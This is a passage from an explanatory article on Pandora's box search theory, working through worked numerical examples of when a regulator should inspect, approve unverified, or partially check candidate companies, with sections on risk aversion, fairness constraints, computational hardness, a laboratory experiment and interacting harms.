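The planner refuses any candidate whose harm exceeds the benefit, so the size of that harm does not change the payoff of any sensible plan. Even a very risk-averse planner therefore has no reason to change the order of inspection because of how large such harms are. The same is true if a regulator expresses its caution by giving extra weight to severe harms. If it counts a harm of 20 as 2,000, the order remains B, A, C and the plan is still worth 8.24.

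Harms between t and b are different, because the planner may end up admitting a candidate that causes one. Whether their size affects the order depends on what the planner is risk-averse about. Suppose first that it is risk-averse about the final outcome but simply subtracts inspection costs. Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, prove that Weitzman's rule stays optimal if the searcher's payoff is any increasing function u of the best prize, minus search costs. The reservation value z then solves k = E[max(u(x) − u(z), 0)]. Outcomes below z still contribute nothing to this expectation, so the size of harms above the threshold still does not affect the order.

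The shape of u can change the order in another way. Suppose the regulator gains nothing from net value above 10. B's success then counts as 10 instead of 12, and B's index falls to 7. A's index is still 8, so A is now inspected first. Weitzman expected a curved utility function to shift the search towards less risky candidates in this way.

The result can fail if the planner is averse to risk in its total payoff, inspection costs included. Suppose only A and B apply, and the regulator wants to end up with at least 5 after paying for inspections. It counts each unit of shortfall as a loss of 10. If A's bad outcome is a harm of 20, the regulator should start with B, which gives an average score of 0.41, against 0.01 for starting with A. If A's bad outcome is a harm of 3, it should start with A, which scores 7.80 against 7.41. Starting with A then guarantees the regulator at least 5.4, because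 even a bad result leaves it with a company worth 7 and only one inspection to pay for. If it starts with B, it may pay for two inspections and end up with 3.9. A risk-neutral regulator would start with B in both cases.

A risk-averse planner's decisions also depend on what it has already spent, which Weitzman's rule ignores. Weitzman says that the best policy for such a planner is typically complicated, especially when the boxes differ.

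### When the inspection is itself dangerous

Some inspections can cause damage. To measure a satellite's interference, for example, a regulator might have it transmit at full power, which could ruin a telescope's receiver. If 1 − β is the chance of such an accident, the reservation value solves the equation given earlier for delays, k = β E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z. The last term now stands for the risk to whatever the planner could have taken instead. For a candidate that is either harmless or too harmful to admit, the solution is

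z = (βpb − k)/(βp + 1 − β),

provided that it is positive. Suppose inspecting B carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident, while inspecting A and C is safe. B's reservation value falls from 9 to 7.1, and the regulator should start with A. Doing so yields 7.67, compared with 7.27 for starting with B. Any accident risk above 5 per cent is enough to put B behind A.

With the 10 per cent risk, benefit and harm can no longer be separated, because the harm threshold b − z depends on the candidate's own benefit. An extra unit of benefit raises B's reservation value z by only about 0.8, since a more valuable fallback is also a bigger loss if there is an accident.

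The accident in Weitzman's model destroys the rewards but does no further damage. If it would also cause a loss D, the planner should add the expected loss, (1 − β)D, to the inspection cost. A loss of 30 at a 10 per cent risk adds 3 to the cost of inspecting B and lowers its reservation value to about 1.6, which puts B last in the inspection order. An accident's severity counts in full, unlike that of a harm revealed by inspection, because the planner cannot discover the accident in advance and refuse it.

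Weitzman's gold-mining formula ranks mines by the gold they hold per unit of breakdown risk, and a similar formula applies to rescue work. In *Search and Rescue in the Face of Uncertain Threats*, Lidbetter (2019) considers a team looking for someone hidden in one of several places, where searching any place might end in the team's own capture. If a is the chance that the target is in a given place and s is the chance that the team can search there safely, the team should search places in descending order of a × s/(1 − s). Lidbetter traces this result to earlier work on scheduling unreliable jobs. The formula matches Weitzman's, with a × s as the expected gain and 1 − s as the risk of breakdown.

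For example, suppose the target is in a dangerous place with probability 0.6 and in a safer one with probability 0.4. The team has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a search of the dangerous place and a 90 per cent chance of surviving a search of the safer one. The indices are 2.4 for the dangerous place and 3.6 for the safer one, so the team should search the safer place first even though the target is less likely to be there. It then succeeds 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent if it searches the dangerous place first.

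Lidbetter mainly studies a team that does not know how likely the target is to be in each place and wants the best guarantee against the worst case. Either fixed order guarantees only a 72 per cent chance of success, which is the chance of surviving both searches. The team can raise this to 77.5 per cent, wherever the target is, by choosing the order at random and starting with the more dangerous place 9 times in 13. A team that knows the probabilities should instead start with the safer place.

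### Rules about who may be favoured

A regulator may also have to follow rules about how it treats different groups, such as a requirement to give small companies a fair share of the licences. Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025), in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, study how best to search under such rules when an employer pays to interview candidates from two groups. They take no position on whether employers should have these rules. A parity rule requires equal numbers from each group, a quota sets a minimum share for one group, and a budget rule limits spending. All three rules apply on average over many rounds of hiring, and parity rules and quotas can apply either to interviews or to final selections.

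Their solution assigns a weight, λ, to the rule. Under parity in selection, the planner adds λ to the value of each candidate in the under-represented group and subtracts λ from the value of every other candidate. These adjustments guide the search but are not part of the planner's actual payoff. For any given λ, the planner faces an ordinary Pandora's problem with altered values, so Weitzman's rule solves it.

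The planner then has to find the λ that balances the two groups, but usually no value does so exactly. At the critical λ, some indices are tied. Breaking the ties in favour of one group selects too few candidates from the other, while breaking them the opposite way selects too many. Aminian and colleagues prove that it is optimal to choose at random between these two ways of breaking ties, with probabilities that satisfy the rule exactly.

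Suppose A and B are large companies, C is a small one, and the regulator must admit as many small companies as large ones on average. Without this rule, the regulator admits a large company 90 per cent of the time and C 9 per cent. The critical λ is 1.5, which changes the reservation values to 6.5 for A and 7.5 for both B and C.

| Policy | Chance of admitting C | Chance of admitting A or B | Expected payoff |
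|---|---|---|---|
| No rule: B, A, C | 0.09 | 0.90 | 8.24 |
| Tie broken for B: B, C, A | 0.45 | 0.54 | 7.52 |
| Tie broken for C: C, B, A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 6.17 |
| B, C, A nine times in ten, otherwise C, B, A | 0.495 | 0.495 | 7.39 |
| Toss a coin and inspect only small or only large companies | 0.45 | 0.45 | 6.55 |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the regulator admits the first harmless company it finds. Parity reduces its payoff by about a tenth. Tossing a coin to decide which group to search also achieves parity but lowers the payoff by twice as much, because the regulator cannot turn to the other group when its search fails. Aminian and colleagues show the same pattern with four job candidates. The best search yields 7.06 without a rule and 6.56 under parity, while the coin toss yields 5.75.

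A selection rule changes the benefit of every candidate in a group by the same amount. Their reservation values change by that amount too, so the order within the group stays the same. An inspection rule changes the inspection costs used in the calculation, and this can change the order within a group because the same change in cost affects some reservation values more than others. For example, if a rule called for fewer inspections of large companies, the planner would add the same surcharge to the inspection costs of A and B, and a surcharge above 1.33 would put A ahead of B.

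An inspection rule can also be met without achieving its purpose. Aminian and colleagues describe an employer that meets an interview target by interviewing minority candidates who are cheap to assess but have little chance of being hired. They suggest counting only interviews with high-quality candidates toward the target, and their method still works when this is done.

A limit on average inspection spending can also change the order. The best plan for A, B and C starts with B and costs 2.39 on average, while starting with A costs 1.99. If the regulator can spend only 2.19 on average, it should start with B half the time and with A the other half, which gives an expected payoff of 8.04.

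Aminian and colleagues also simulated hiring from 60 candidates, half from each group, for up to 20 jobs. When interviews understated one group's quality by 30 per cent, the unrestricted employer filled all 20 jobs and hired about ten more people from the favoured group than from the other. Imposing parity reduced the employer's payoff by less than 6 per cent when measured by interview results, but increased it when measured by true quality. That increase depends on the simulation's assumption that the groups are equally good and the interviews are biased, so it is not evidence that parity would benefit employers where this is untrue. With severe bias, strict parity sometimes left jobs unfilled, and a more lenient quota worked better.

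These rules hold only on average, so they suit a regulator that awards many licences better than one that awards a single licence. A regulator choosing once between A, B and C could satisfy parity by choosing the inspection order at random and still admit a large company. Aminian and colleagues leave open how to guarantee balance within a single search, such as the interviews for one executive post.

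## When should a candidate be approved unverified or after a partial check?

A planner should approve a candidate unverified when an inspection is so unlikely to change the decision that it isn't worth the cost. With one candidate, the planner can determine this with two short calculations. With several candidates, Weitzman's rule does not always give the best plan, and finding the best plan can be very hard.

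### One candidate and a sure alternative

Suppose the planner has a fallback worth y and one uninspected candidate. It can keep the fallback, approve the candidate unverified for an average of E[x], or pay k to inspect and then take the better of x and y. Inspection is the best choice only if

k < E[max(x − y, 0)] and k < E[max(y − x, 0)].

The first condition is the familiar test from required inspection, which compares inspecting with keeping the fallback.

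The second condition compares inspecting the candidate with approving it unverified. A planner who would otherwise approve gains from inspecting only when the candidate turns out to be worse than the fallback y, because the planner can then take y instead. The gain is y − x = h − (b − y), the amount by which the harm exceeds b − y, which is the most harm the planner would accept given the fallback.

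Doval turns the second condition into a number for each candidate, the backup value w, which solves

k = E[max(w − x, 0)].

If w is below the reservation value z, the planner should approve the candidate unverified when y is below w, inspect it when y is between w and z, and keep the fallback when y is above z. Information is worth most when y equals E[x], because the planner is then indifferent between approving the candidate unverified and keeping the fallback. If inspection costs more than the information is worth even then, the planner should never inspect the candidate.

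In the previous section, companies A, B and C each caused a harm of either 0 or 20. Suppose the bad outcome is now a harm of 12, while the benefits, probabilities and inspection costs stay the same.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net value if harmless | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Net value if harmful | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| Expected net value | 7.6 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Reservation value z | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Backup value w | 6 | 3 | 4 |

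If A were the only applicant and the status quo were worth 0, the regulator should approve A unverified. That yields 7.6 on average, compared with 6.4 if it inspects A first. With a fallback worth 7, it should inspect A, which yields 7.8 on average. With a fallback worth more than 8, it should neither inspect nor approve A.

The reservation values are the same as before because harms above the threshold t do not affect them. Such harms do lower the backup values, because a planner who approves a candidate unverified cannot refuse it if it proves disastrous, and so suffers the whole harm. Each extra unit of harm in A's bad outcome lowers A's backup value by one unit. At a harm of 20 the backup value is −2, so the regulator should inspect A even if the only fallback is the status quo.

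### Three candidates

With all three companies available, the regulator should inspect B first. If B proves harmful, it should approve A unverified.

| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Approve A unverified at once | 7.60 |
| Inspect A; if it is harmful, inspect B; if B is harmful too, approve C unverified | 7.88 |
| Inspect B, then A, then C, and approve nobody unverified | 8.24 |
| Inspect B; if it is harmful, inspect A; if A is harmful too, approve C unverified | 8.28 |
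| Inspect B; if it is harmful, approve A unverified | 8.30 |

The last two plans are close, and a formula from Doval explains the difference. A candidate's expected net value equals the average of its net value once values below w are raised to w and values above z are lowered to z. For A, the formula gives 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6. Approving A unverified is therefore like receiving 8 if A is harmless and 6 if it is harmful, with no inspection cost. If the regulator inspects A instead, it effectively receives 8 if A is harmless and the value of its next best option if A is harmful. That option, approving C unverified, is worth 5.8, slightly less than 6, so inspecting A isn't worth the cost.

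The best plan depends on A's worst harm. If that harm were above 12.2 instead of 12, the regulator should inspect A after finding B harmful. If it were below 5, the regulator should approve A without any inspections. A regulator that gives extra weight to severe harms will therefore inspect more, whereas the same extra weight did not change its plan when inspection was required.

When all the bad harms are 20, as in the previous section, the option to approve unverified is worthless because the backup values are −2, −5 and −4, all below the status quo. Doval proves that whenever the planner's fallback is at least as high as every remaining backup value, Weitzman's rule is optimal from then on. The plan worth 8.24 is therefore the best even for a regulator that can skip inspections.

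### How the order can change

In the example above, the regulator still starts with the company Weitzman's rule would choose. Doval gives an example in which it is better to start elsewhere. A student has offers from several schools and can visit each one to learn how well it suits them, or accept an offer without visiting. Each visit costs 0.25, and going to no school is worth 0.

| School | Possible values | Reservation value |
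|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | 4 |
| E | 0 or 3, equally likely | 2.5 |
| F | 0, 1.5 or 10, with probabilities 2/3, 17/60 and 1/20 | 5 |

Suppose first that the student has offers only from D and E. If visits are compulsory, the student should start with D. Finding a value of 5 there ends the search, so the student makes 1.75 visits on average. Starting with E would always lead to two visits, because D is worth checking even after finding a value of 3.

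If visits are optional, the student should start with E. Both plans always end at the better school, but starting with E takes fewer visits on average. When E is worth 0, the student can accept D unseen because D is worth at least 1, so the average number of visits falls to 1.5. Starting with D still takes 1.75, because E is too risky to accept unseen.

Once the student visits D, they can no longer accept it without paying for a visit. D is the better school to visit first if the student is going to visit both, but it is also the better one to keep as an unvisited fallback. Doval proves that a planner should inspect another candidate before the one with the highest reservation value only if the planner might later approve the skipped candidate unverified or depart from Weitzman's order again.

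Now add school F, which the student should visit first. If F is worth 10, the student accepts it. If F is worth 0, the student faces the two-school problem again and should visit E next. If F is worth 1.5, Doval has the student visit D next, although visiting E next would be equally good. If the middle value is 2 instead of 1.5, visiting D next is strictly better, yielding 2.69 rather than 2.63. The best order is then adaptive, since whether to visit D or E next depends on what the student finds at F.

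This happens because a good find at F makes it less useful to hold D in reserve. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (2026) contains a smaller example, with two alternatives. The only optimal choice is to inspect the first alternative if the fallback is worth 0 and the second if it is worth 0.5. No index rule can produce this switch, because an index depends only on a candidate's own features, which are the same in both cases.

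### When the best plan is known

Doval identifies several situations in which the best plan is still simple. In one, the candidates' ranges from w to z are nested, so a candidate with a higher reservation value has a lower backup value. The best candidate to inspect is then the worst to approve unverified, and the planner has no reason to save it for approval without inspection. The planner should follow Weitzman's rule until one candidate is left, then apply the one-candidate test.

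For example, the ranges are nested if all inspections cost the same and the candidates have the same average net value but differ in the spread of their outcomes, because greater spread raises z and lowers w. Weitzman's order also still holds if inspections cost the same and the net values have the same symmetric distribution around different averages, provided these averages are close enough together.

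The three companies almost fit the nested case. B's range (3 to 9) contains both A's (6 to 8) and C's (4 to 6), but A's does not contain C's, so the regulator may approve A unverified while C is still available.

Doval also solves the case in which each candidate has a good and a bad outcome, the bad outcomes are equally bad, and inspections cost the same. The regulator can then do best by first inspecting a candidate that is less likely to be good but would be worth more if it were. Suppose that each inspection costs 1, one company has a net value of 10 with probability 0.8, and another has a net value of 12 with probability 0.3. Both are otherwise worth 0. Their reservation values are 8.75 and 8.67, so if inspection is required, the regulator should start with the safer company. If inspection is optional, it should inspect the riskier company first and, if that company turns out to be worth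 0, approve the safer one unverified. This plan has an expected value of 8.2 after inspection costs, compared with 8 for approving the safer company at once and 7.72 for inspecting it first.

In this class of problems, once the planner departs from Weitzman's order, it never inspects the candidate it passed over. It treats that candidate as a fallback worth its expected net value and applies Weitzman's rule to the rest. The planner needs to compute at most 4n numbers to find the best plan for n candidates.

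### One candidate at most is held in reserve

Outside these special cases, some optimal plan still has a manageable form, with two phases. Fu, Li and Liu (2022) prove this in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, and Beyhaghi and Cai (2022) prove it independently in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*.

In the first phase, the planner follows a fixed list of candidates, inspecting each in order except the last, which is earmarked for unverified approval. Each step has a cutoff. If the best candidate inspected so far meets the current cutoff, the planner moves permanently to the second phase and applies Weitzman's rule to all remaining candidates. These include the earmarked candidate, which the planner may now approve only after inspecting it. If no cutoff is met, the planner approves the earmarked candidate unverified.

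In the school example, the list is F, E, D, and D is earmarked. The cutoff after visiting F is 1.5, which is why the student was indifferent at that value. If F turns out to be worth more than 1.5, the student visits D and then, if necessary, E, following Weitzman's order. If F is worth less, the student visits E next and accepts D unseen if E is also disappointing.

Beyhaghi and Cai prove that one earmarked candidate is enough by showing that, for any set of uninspected candidates, there is a cutoff for the planner's best find so far. If the find is above the cutoff, the planner doesn't need unverified approval. If it is below, the planner can do as well by following the plan it would have followed with a fallback of 0. Results below the cutoff therefore never change the plan, so a planner that sees only such results follows a single path, which can end in the unverified approval of only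 one candidate. Guha and colleagues had already proved this result in 2008, in a study of wireless channels, for candidates with finitely many possible values.

The result also limits how adaptive the order needs to be. The planner can write down both orders in advance and use what it finds only to decide whether and when to switch.

### Why the best list is hard to find

Once the planner knows the first-phase list, it can calculate the cutoffs quickly, but Fu and colleagues prove that choosing the list is NP-hard.

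The proof uses candidates whose net value can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, with probabilities and costs chosen so that the planner only has to decide the order of inspection. The planner accepts a candidate worth 1 at once, and switches to Weitzman's rule after finding one worth 1/2. If every candidate but the last turns out to be worth 0, the planner approves the last one unverified.

Fu and colleagues then show that choosing the order can amount to solving Partition, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a given set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Their construction turns each number into a candidate whose chance of a good result is proportional to that number, and adds two special candidates.

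The first special candidate is so expensive to inspect that the planner should put it last and hope to approve it unverified. The second is almost certain to be worth 1/2, and if inspection reveals that value, the planner should switch to Weitzman's rule. This is a reason to inspect it early, but its low reservation value is a reason to inspect it late. The best order puts it somewhere in the middle, with some ordinary candidates before it and the rest after it. Fu and colleagues set the remaining quantities so that the planner loses least when the numbers on the two sides have sums as close to equal as possible. Finding the best order would therefore show whether an equal split exists.

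The argument requires three possible values. If every candidate is worth either 0 or 1, a fast algorithm finds the best plan, even when inspection costs differ.

The hard cases also depend on very precise probabilities. With ten numbers to split, the construction uses a probability of less than one in 10²⁴. No regulator knows its probabilities that precisely, so the proof gives little reason to expect large losses from a simpler plan.

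### Plans that come close

A planner can guarantee at least half of the best achievable payoff by either following Weitzman's rule or approving the candidate with the highest expected net value without inspection, whichever is better. Any plan's payoff is the sum of what it earns from inspected candidates, after all costs, and what it earns from unverified approvals. Weitzman's rule earns at least as much as the first part, and the second part cannot exceed the highest expected net value. The payoffs of these two plans therefore add up to at least the best achievable payoff, so the larger one is at least half of it.

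*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) proposes committing policies, in which the planner decides in advance which candidate, if any, it might approve unverified, and commits to never inspecting that one. The planner treats that candidate's expected net value as a fallback and applies Weitzman's rule to the others. With n candidates there are n + 1 such policies, so the planner can compute the value of each and use the best.

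Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best committing policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the optimum. Beyhaghi and Cai raised the guarantee to 80 per cent for all distributions, and examples with two candidates show that it cannot be higher. In the example with companies A, B and C, committing to A is optimal. With schools D and E, the best committing policy achieves about 98 per cent of the optimum. It falls short because the student should sometimes visit D and sometimes accept it unseen, and a committing policy allows only one of these.

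Both 2022 papers also give approximation schemes, which compute a plan within any nonzero margin of the optimum that the planner chooses, such as 1 per cent. The schemes sort the planner's possible best finds into a fixed number of levels, which leaves few enough situations to search through.

The main obstacle is that the payoff can be a small difference between a high-value find and high inspection costs, so rounding can distort it. Fu and colleagues avoid this by rounding what the planner already has but calculating each new gain from the exact values. Beyhaghi and Cai first rewrite the payoff so that the costs disappear, much as the investor's deal did in the proof of Weitzman's rule, and then try many ways of rounding.

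For any fixed margin, the computing time grows only as a power of the number of candidates. But in the general framework that Fu and colleagues use, that power rises faster than exponentially as the margin shrinks. The schemes therefore answer a theoretical question, and a regulator would do better to compare committing policies.

### Local hedging

In *Local hedging for Pandora's box with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024), the planner randomly labels each candidate either "inspect before approval" or "approve only unverified" before the search starts. The planner draws each label separately, with probabilities that depend only on that candidate's own features. The planner then applies Weitzman's rule, treating each "approve only unverified" candidate as if its value were known to be its average.

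Scully and Doval study the loss-minimising form of the problem, in which the planner must admit somebody. They prove that with local hedging, the total of harm and inspection costs is on average at most 4/3 of the lowest achievable average.

An extreme case shows where the 4/3 comes from. Suppose a candidate is almost certainly harmless but has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, so that its average harm is 10. Inspecting it costs 5. If the planner has another option with a sure harm of 10, it should inspect the candidate, because the expected harm plus the inspection cost is then about 5, compared with 10 for approving the candidate unverified. If every alternative is worse than the catastrophe, the planner will approve the candidate whatever an inspection finds. It should then approve the candidate unverified, because inspecting it would raise the expected total from 10 to 15.

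A planner who decides how to treat this candidate without looking at the alternatives cannot tell which of the two situations applies. If the planner chooses "inspect" with probability 2/3, the average total is about 6.7 in the first situation and 13.3 in the second, each 4/3 of the lowest possible total for that situation. Any other probability gives a higher total in one of the two.

Each candidate's label doesn't depend on the other candidates, so the method also works when the planner has to select several at once. It converts many existing methods for required inspection into methods for optional inspection, and worsens their approximation guarantees by a factor of at most 4/3.

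The guarantee for local hedging is weaker when the planner wants to maximise net value than when the aim is to minimise harm, because if the benefits only just exceed the harms, doing a third more harm than necessary can cancel the whole gain. The guarantee falls to half of the optimum, and a follow-up paper raises it to 58.2 per cent. Committing policies guarantee 80 per cent, so local hedging is most useful when the planner has to admit somebody or is choosing a whole set of candidates.

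### Partial checks

Regulators can often inspect a candidate partially, for example by reading a company's technical documents before paying for measurements. In *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025) study a planner who can choose between a full inspection, which reveals a candidate's exact value, and a partial check, which costs less and reveals only a signal. The planner uses the signal to update the probabilities of the candidate's possible values. The planner may start with a partial check or go straight to the full inspection, but must complete a full inspection before admitting a candidate.

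Suppose the regulator can commission a desk study of company B for 0.3, while the full measurement still costs 1.5. A harmless company always passes the desk study, and a harmful one fails it four times in five. B has an even chance of being harmless, so it passes 60 per cent of the time. A regulator that measures B only after a pass spends 0.3 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.2 on average, and still learns that B is harmless whenever it is.

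Aouad and colleagues give each partial check its own threshold s, which corresponds to the reservation value. If T is the result of the check and k′ is its cost, then s solves

k′ = E[max(0, E[max(x − s, 0) | T] − k)].

The inner part is the gain from continuing to a full inspection after result T. The planner continues only if this gain is positive. For B, s is 9.6, compared with a reservation value of 9 for the full inspection alone. In the original example, where the bad harm is 20 and inspection is required, the desk study raises the regulator's expected payoff from 8.24 to 8.54.

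The benefit of a partial check can be much larger. Aouad and colleagues describe a large supply of boxes that each cost 100 to open fully and are equally likely to contain a prize of 110 or nothing. A searcher who can only open boxes fully should not open any. If a partial check costs almost nothing and reveals whether a box contains the prize, the searcher can earn almost 10 by fully opening one that does.

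A partial check isn't always worth doing, even when it is cheap. In another of their examples, an employer is considering one applicant, who has a 1 per cent chance of being exceptional and worth 2. Otherwise, the applicant's worth is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A full interview costs 1/3 and a short screening costs a hundredth of that. An employer with nobody else should go straight to the full interview, because no screening result would change the decision to interview. An employer who already has somebody worth 1 should screen first and interview only an exceptional applicant. The best way to inspect therefore depends on the fallback, so no index rule is optimal here either.

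Aouad and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard, even if each candidate has only two possible values and the partial check has only two possible results. But much of Weitzman's rule still holds. The planner should stop exactly when its best find is at least as high as every remaining threshold. If the highest threshold belongs to a full inspection, that inspection should come next. Choosing the next step is hard only when the highest threshold belongs to a partial check, and Aouad and colleagues identify many such cases in which the check should come next.

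In their simulations, these results determined the best action in more than 92 per cent of the situations a planner could face, on average, and the share rose with the number of boxes. This figure does not measure how much payoff a planner would lose in the other situations. They also prove that the best policy that decides in advance whether each box's first inspection will be partial or full earns at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the optimal payoff. In the simulations, this policy came very close to the optimum, both on average and in the worst case. Choosing the type of inspection by comparing each box's two thresholds was also nearly optimal when there were many boxes. The simulations used invented data, and the direct comparisons with the optimum come from small problems because exact solutions were impractical at around ten boxes.

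The problem is hard because the planner can skip the partial check. If every candidate must go through a fixed sequence, such as a desk study of documents followed by measurements, the planner can compute an index for each stage. *Matching with Nested and Bundled Pandora Boxes* (2024) gives a step-by-step optimal solution for this case. A regulator that makes the desk study compulsory would have an easier problem, but it would pay for some unnecessary desk studies.

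The planner could also approve a candidate after a partial check alone, which the model of Aouad and colleagues does not allow. To decide when to do so, the planner can still use the one-candidate test, with the updated probabilities. In the version where the bad harm is 12 and the regulator can gain 7.6 by approving A unverified, suppose B passes the desk study. B is then harmless with probability 5/6, and its expected net value is 10. A full measurement would help only if B were harmful, in which case the regulator could switch to A and gain 7.6. The average gain is 7.6/6, or about 1.3, which is less than the measurement's cost of 1.5, so the regulator should approve B without a full measurement. If B fails the desk study, the regulator should approve A unverified.

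This plan yields 8.74, compared with 8.30 without the desk study. But if the harm in B's bad outcome were above 13.4, the regulator should carry out the full measurement even after a pass.

### What people do in the laboratory

Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris (2022), in *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, tested whether people change the order in which they inspect boxes when they can choose one without opening it. They recruited 60 people at the University of Cyprus and gave each 100 rounds with two boxes. The risky box had a 25 per cent chance of containing 100 coins. The safe box had a 50 per cent chance of containing X coins, where participants knew X and it varied between 41 and 99 across rounds. Opening a box cost 20 coins.

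Half of the participants could keep only a box they had opened. The other half could also keep the second box unopened, but still had to open at least one. Each participant faced the same sequence of boxes as a counterpart in the other group.

Under required inspection, the best plan is to open the risky box first when X is below 60 and the safe box first when X is above 60. Under optional inspection, the best plan is always to open the risky box first and, if it is empty, take the safe box unopened.

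| | Required inspection | Optional inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the risky box first | 31.1% | 76.3% |
| Opened the risky box first, last 50 rounds | 28.7% | 82.7% |
| Made the best first move | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Followed the best plan throughout the round | 58.1% | 75.1% |

The large difference in the first row is strong evidence that people respond to the rule in the direction the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that they follow the best plan. Under required inspection, X should fall below 60 in about 32 per cent of rounds, which is close to the observed 31.1 per cent. But participants made the wrong first move in a quarter of the rounds, and their errors in the two directions roughly cancelled out.

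Participants earned about 14.65 coins more per round with optional inspection than with required inspection. A perfect player would have gained about 13 coins from the option, so most of the difference probably comes from the option itself, not from better decisions.

The participants with optional inspection also improved with practice, while those with required inspection did not. To find out why, Lykopoulos and colleagues ran four more treatments in which X stayed at 50 or at 90 throughout. The difference in earnings remained, but the difference in learning disappeared, which suggests that required inspection had been harder to learn because its best plan changed with X.

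The experiment tests which box people inspect first, but not whether they recognise when to inspect nothing, because the first inspection was compulsory. Lykopoulos and colleagues imposed this rule so that both groups would face the same first choice. Without it, opening a box would never have been worth 20 coins. The best plan would have been to take the risky box unopened when X was below 50 and the safe box unopened when X was above 50.

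## What happens when the harm one candidate does depends on who else is admitted?

Weitzman's rule values each candidate separately, so it can fail when the planner may admit several candidates and the harm each one does depends on which others are admitted.

### Harms that depend on who gets what

Economists developed the idea of an identity-dependent externality to study auctions. The motivating example in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) was Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Several countries wanted weapons or fissionable material from Ukraine. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that others would get them, so they paid Ukraine to dismantle them. In 1994 the United States gave $350 million towards the dismantling, on top of other aid.

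In the model, a seller has one object and several possible buyers. If buyer i gets the object, it gains bᵢ and every other buyer j suffers a harm αᵢⱼ, which depends on both i and j. The object could be a patent that would let one firm undercut its rivals, or a polluting plant that might go to any of several towns.

Suppose one country would gain 5 from having the weapons and would harm two others by 4 each. The seller earns most by keeping the weapons and charging each of the two threatened countries almost 4. They pay because the seller will otherwise sell to the first country. If that country's gain were 10, the seller would earn more by selling to it for almost 10.

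When everyone knows all the gains and harms, the seller sells only if the buyer's gain is at least the total harm to the others. This is the test of whether b − h is positive, with h as the sum of the harms that buyer i would do. When there is only one object to sell, or one place to fill, each buyer's harms reduce to a single number, so Weitzman's rule can handle identity-dependent externalities. Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited to a single unit. With several places, the planner also has to know how the harms combine.

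### When harms simply add up

Suppose the planner may admit any number of candidates and the total harm is the sum of the harms from those admitted. As before, let A equal 1 for each candidate the planner admits and I equal 1 for each one it inspects, and let both equal 0 otherwise. The payoff is the sum over candidates of A(b − h) − Ik, and no term in this sum involves two candidates. If the harms are also independent, the planner has n separate one-candidate problems and can apply the earlier test to each, in any order.

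In the earlier example with required inspection, companies A, B and C each had a harm of 0 or 20. Their separate problems are worth 6.4, 4.5 and 5.4, so a regulator with room for all three earns the sum, 16.3. If the number of places is limited, the companies compete for them again.

| Places available | Best plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect B, A and C in that order until one is harmless | 8.24 |
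| 2 | Inspect B and A, then C unless both are harmless | 14.14 |
| 3 | Inspect all three | 16.30 |

A limit on places means that admitting one candidate can exclude another, but the index rule still works when the planner selects a fixed number of candidates and their total value is the sum of their individual values.

### A loss with a ceiling

Harms can also interact directly. Once interference has made a telescope useless, more interference does no further damage. Bobbio and colleagues include this limit in their model of a single entrant. The incumbent can give up the resource, so it never loses more than the resource is worth. With two entrants, the same limit would apply to their combined harm, so the harm one adds would depend on the harm the other does.

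Suppose the protected band is worth 10 to the astronomers. Two companies would each gain 6 from using it, and each would do harm of 1 (mild) or 9 (severe), independently and with equal probability. The astronomers lose the sum of the harms, up to a maximum of 10. Inspection costs 2.7 per company, and the regulator may admit only companies it has inspected.

A mild company alone is worth 6 − 1 = 5, and a severe one alone is worth 6 − 9 = −3. Two mild companies together are worth 12 − 2 = 10. One mild and one severe company together are worth 12 − 10 = 2, less than the mild one alone, so the regulator should admit only the mild one. Two severe companies together gain 12 and destroy something worth 10, for a net value of 2, so the regulator should admit both, even though neither would be acceptable alone.

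If the first company turns out to be mild, the regulator already has a value of 5. Inspecting the second would add another 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average, which is less than the inspection fee of 2.7, so the regulator stops. If the first is severe, the regulator has nothing worth admitting. Inspecting the second then yields either 5 or 2, an average of 3.5, which exceeds the fee by 0.8, so the regulator continues.

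| Result | Probability | Decision | Payoff after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company mild | 1/2 | Admit it without inspecting the second | 5 − 2.7 = 2.3 |
| First severe, second mild | 1/4 | Admit only the second | 5 − 5.4 = −0.4 |
| Both severe | 1/4 | Admit both | 2 − 5.4 = −3.4 |

The average is 0.2. Every other plan does worse:

| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Inspect nobody | 0 |
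| Inspect one company, then stop | −0.2 |
| Inspect one; if it is mild, inspect the other | −0.3 |
| Inspect one; if it is severe, inspect the other | 0.2 |
| Inspect both regardless | 0.1 |

The gain is small, but it does not depend on these exact numbers. With a ceiling of 10, the same plan is best at any inspection cost between 2.5 and about 2.83. At a cost of 2.7, the search is worth starting only if the ceiling is below 10.8.

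The result depends on inspection being required. A regulator that could admit both companies without inspecting them would earn 12 − 8 = 4 on average, because the astronomers' expected loss is 8. That is far more than it would earn under any plan with an inspection.

### Why no separate index can find this plan

Each company's reservation value solves 2.7 = 0.5 × (5 − z), which gives z = −0.4. Weitzman's rule would therefore inspect neither company.

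No other index computed from one company alone would solve the problem. The regulator should inspect one of the companies when both apply, but should not inspect a company that applies alone. The company's benefit, inspection cost and distribution of harm are the same in both cases, as is the status quo, so any index computed from them is also the same, and the regulator cannot use it to decide when to inspect.

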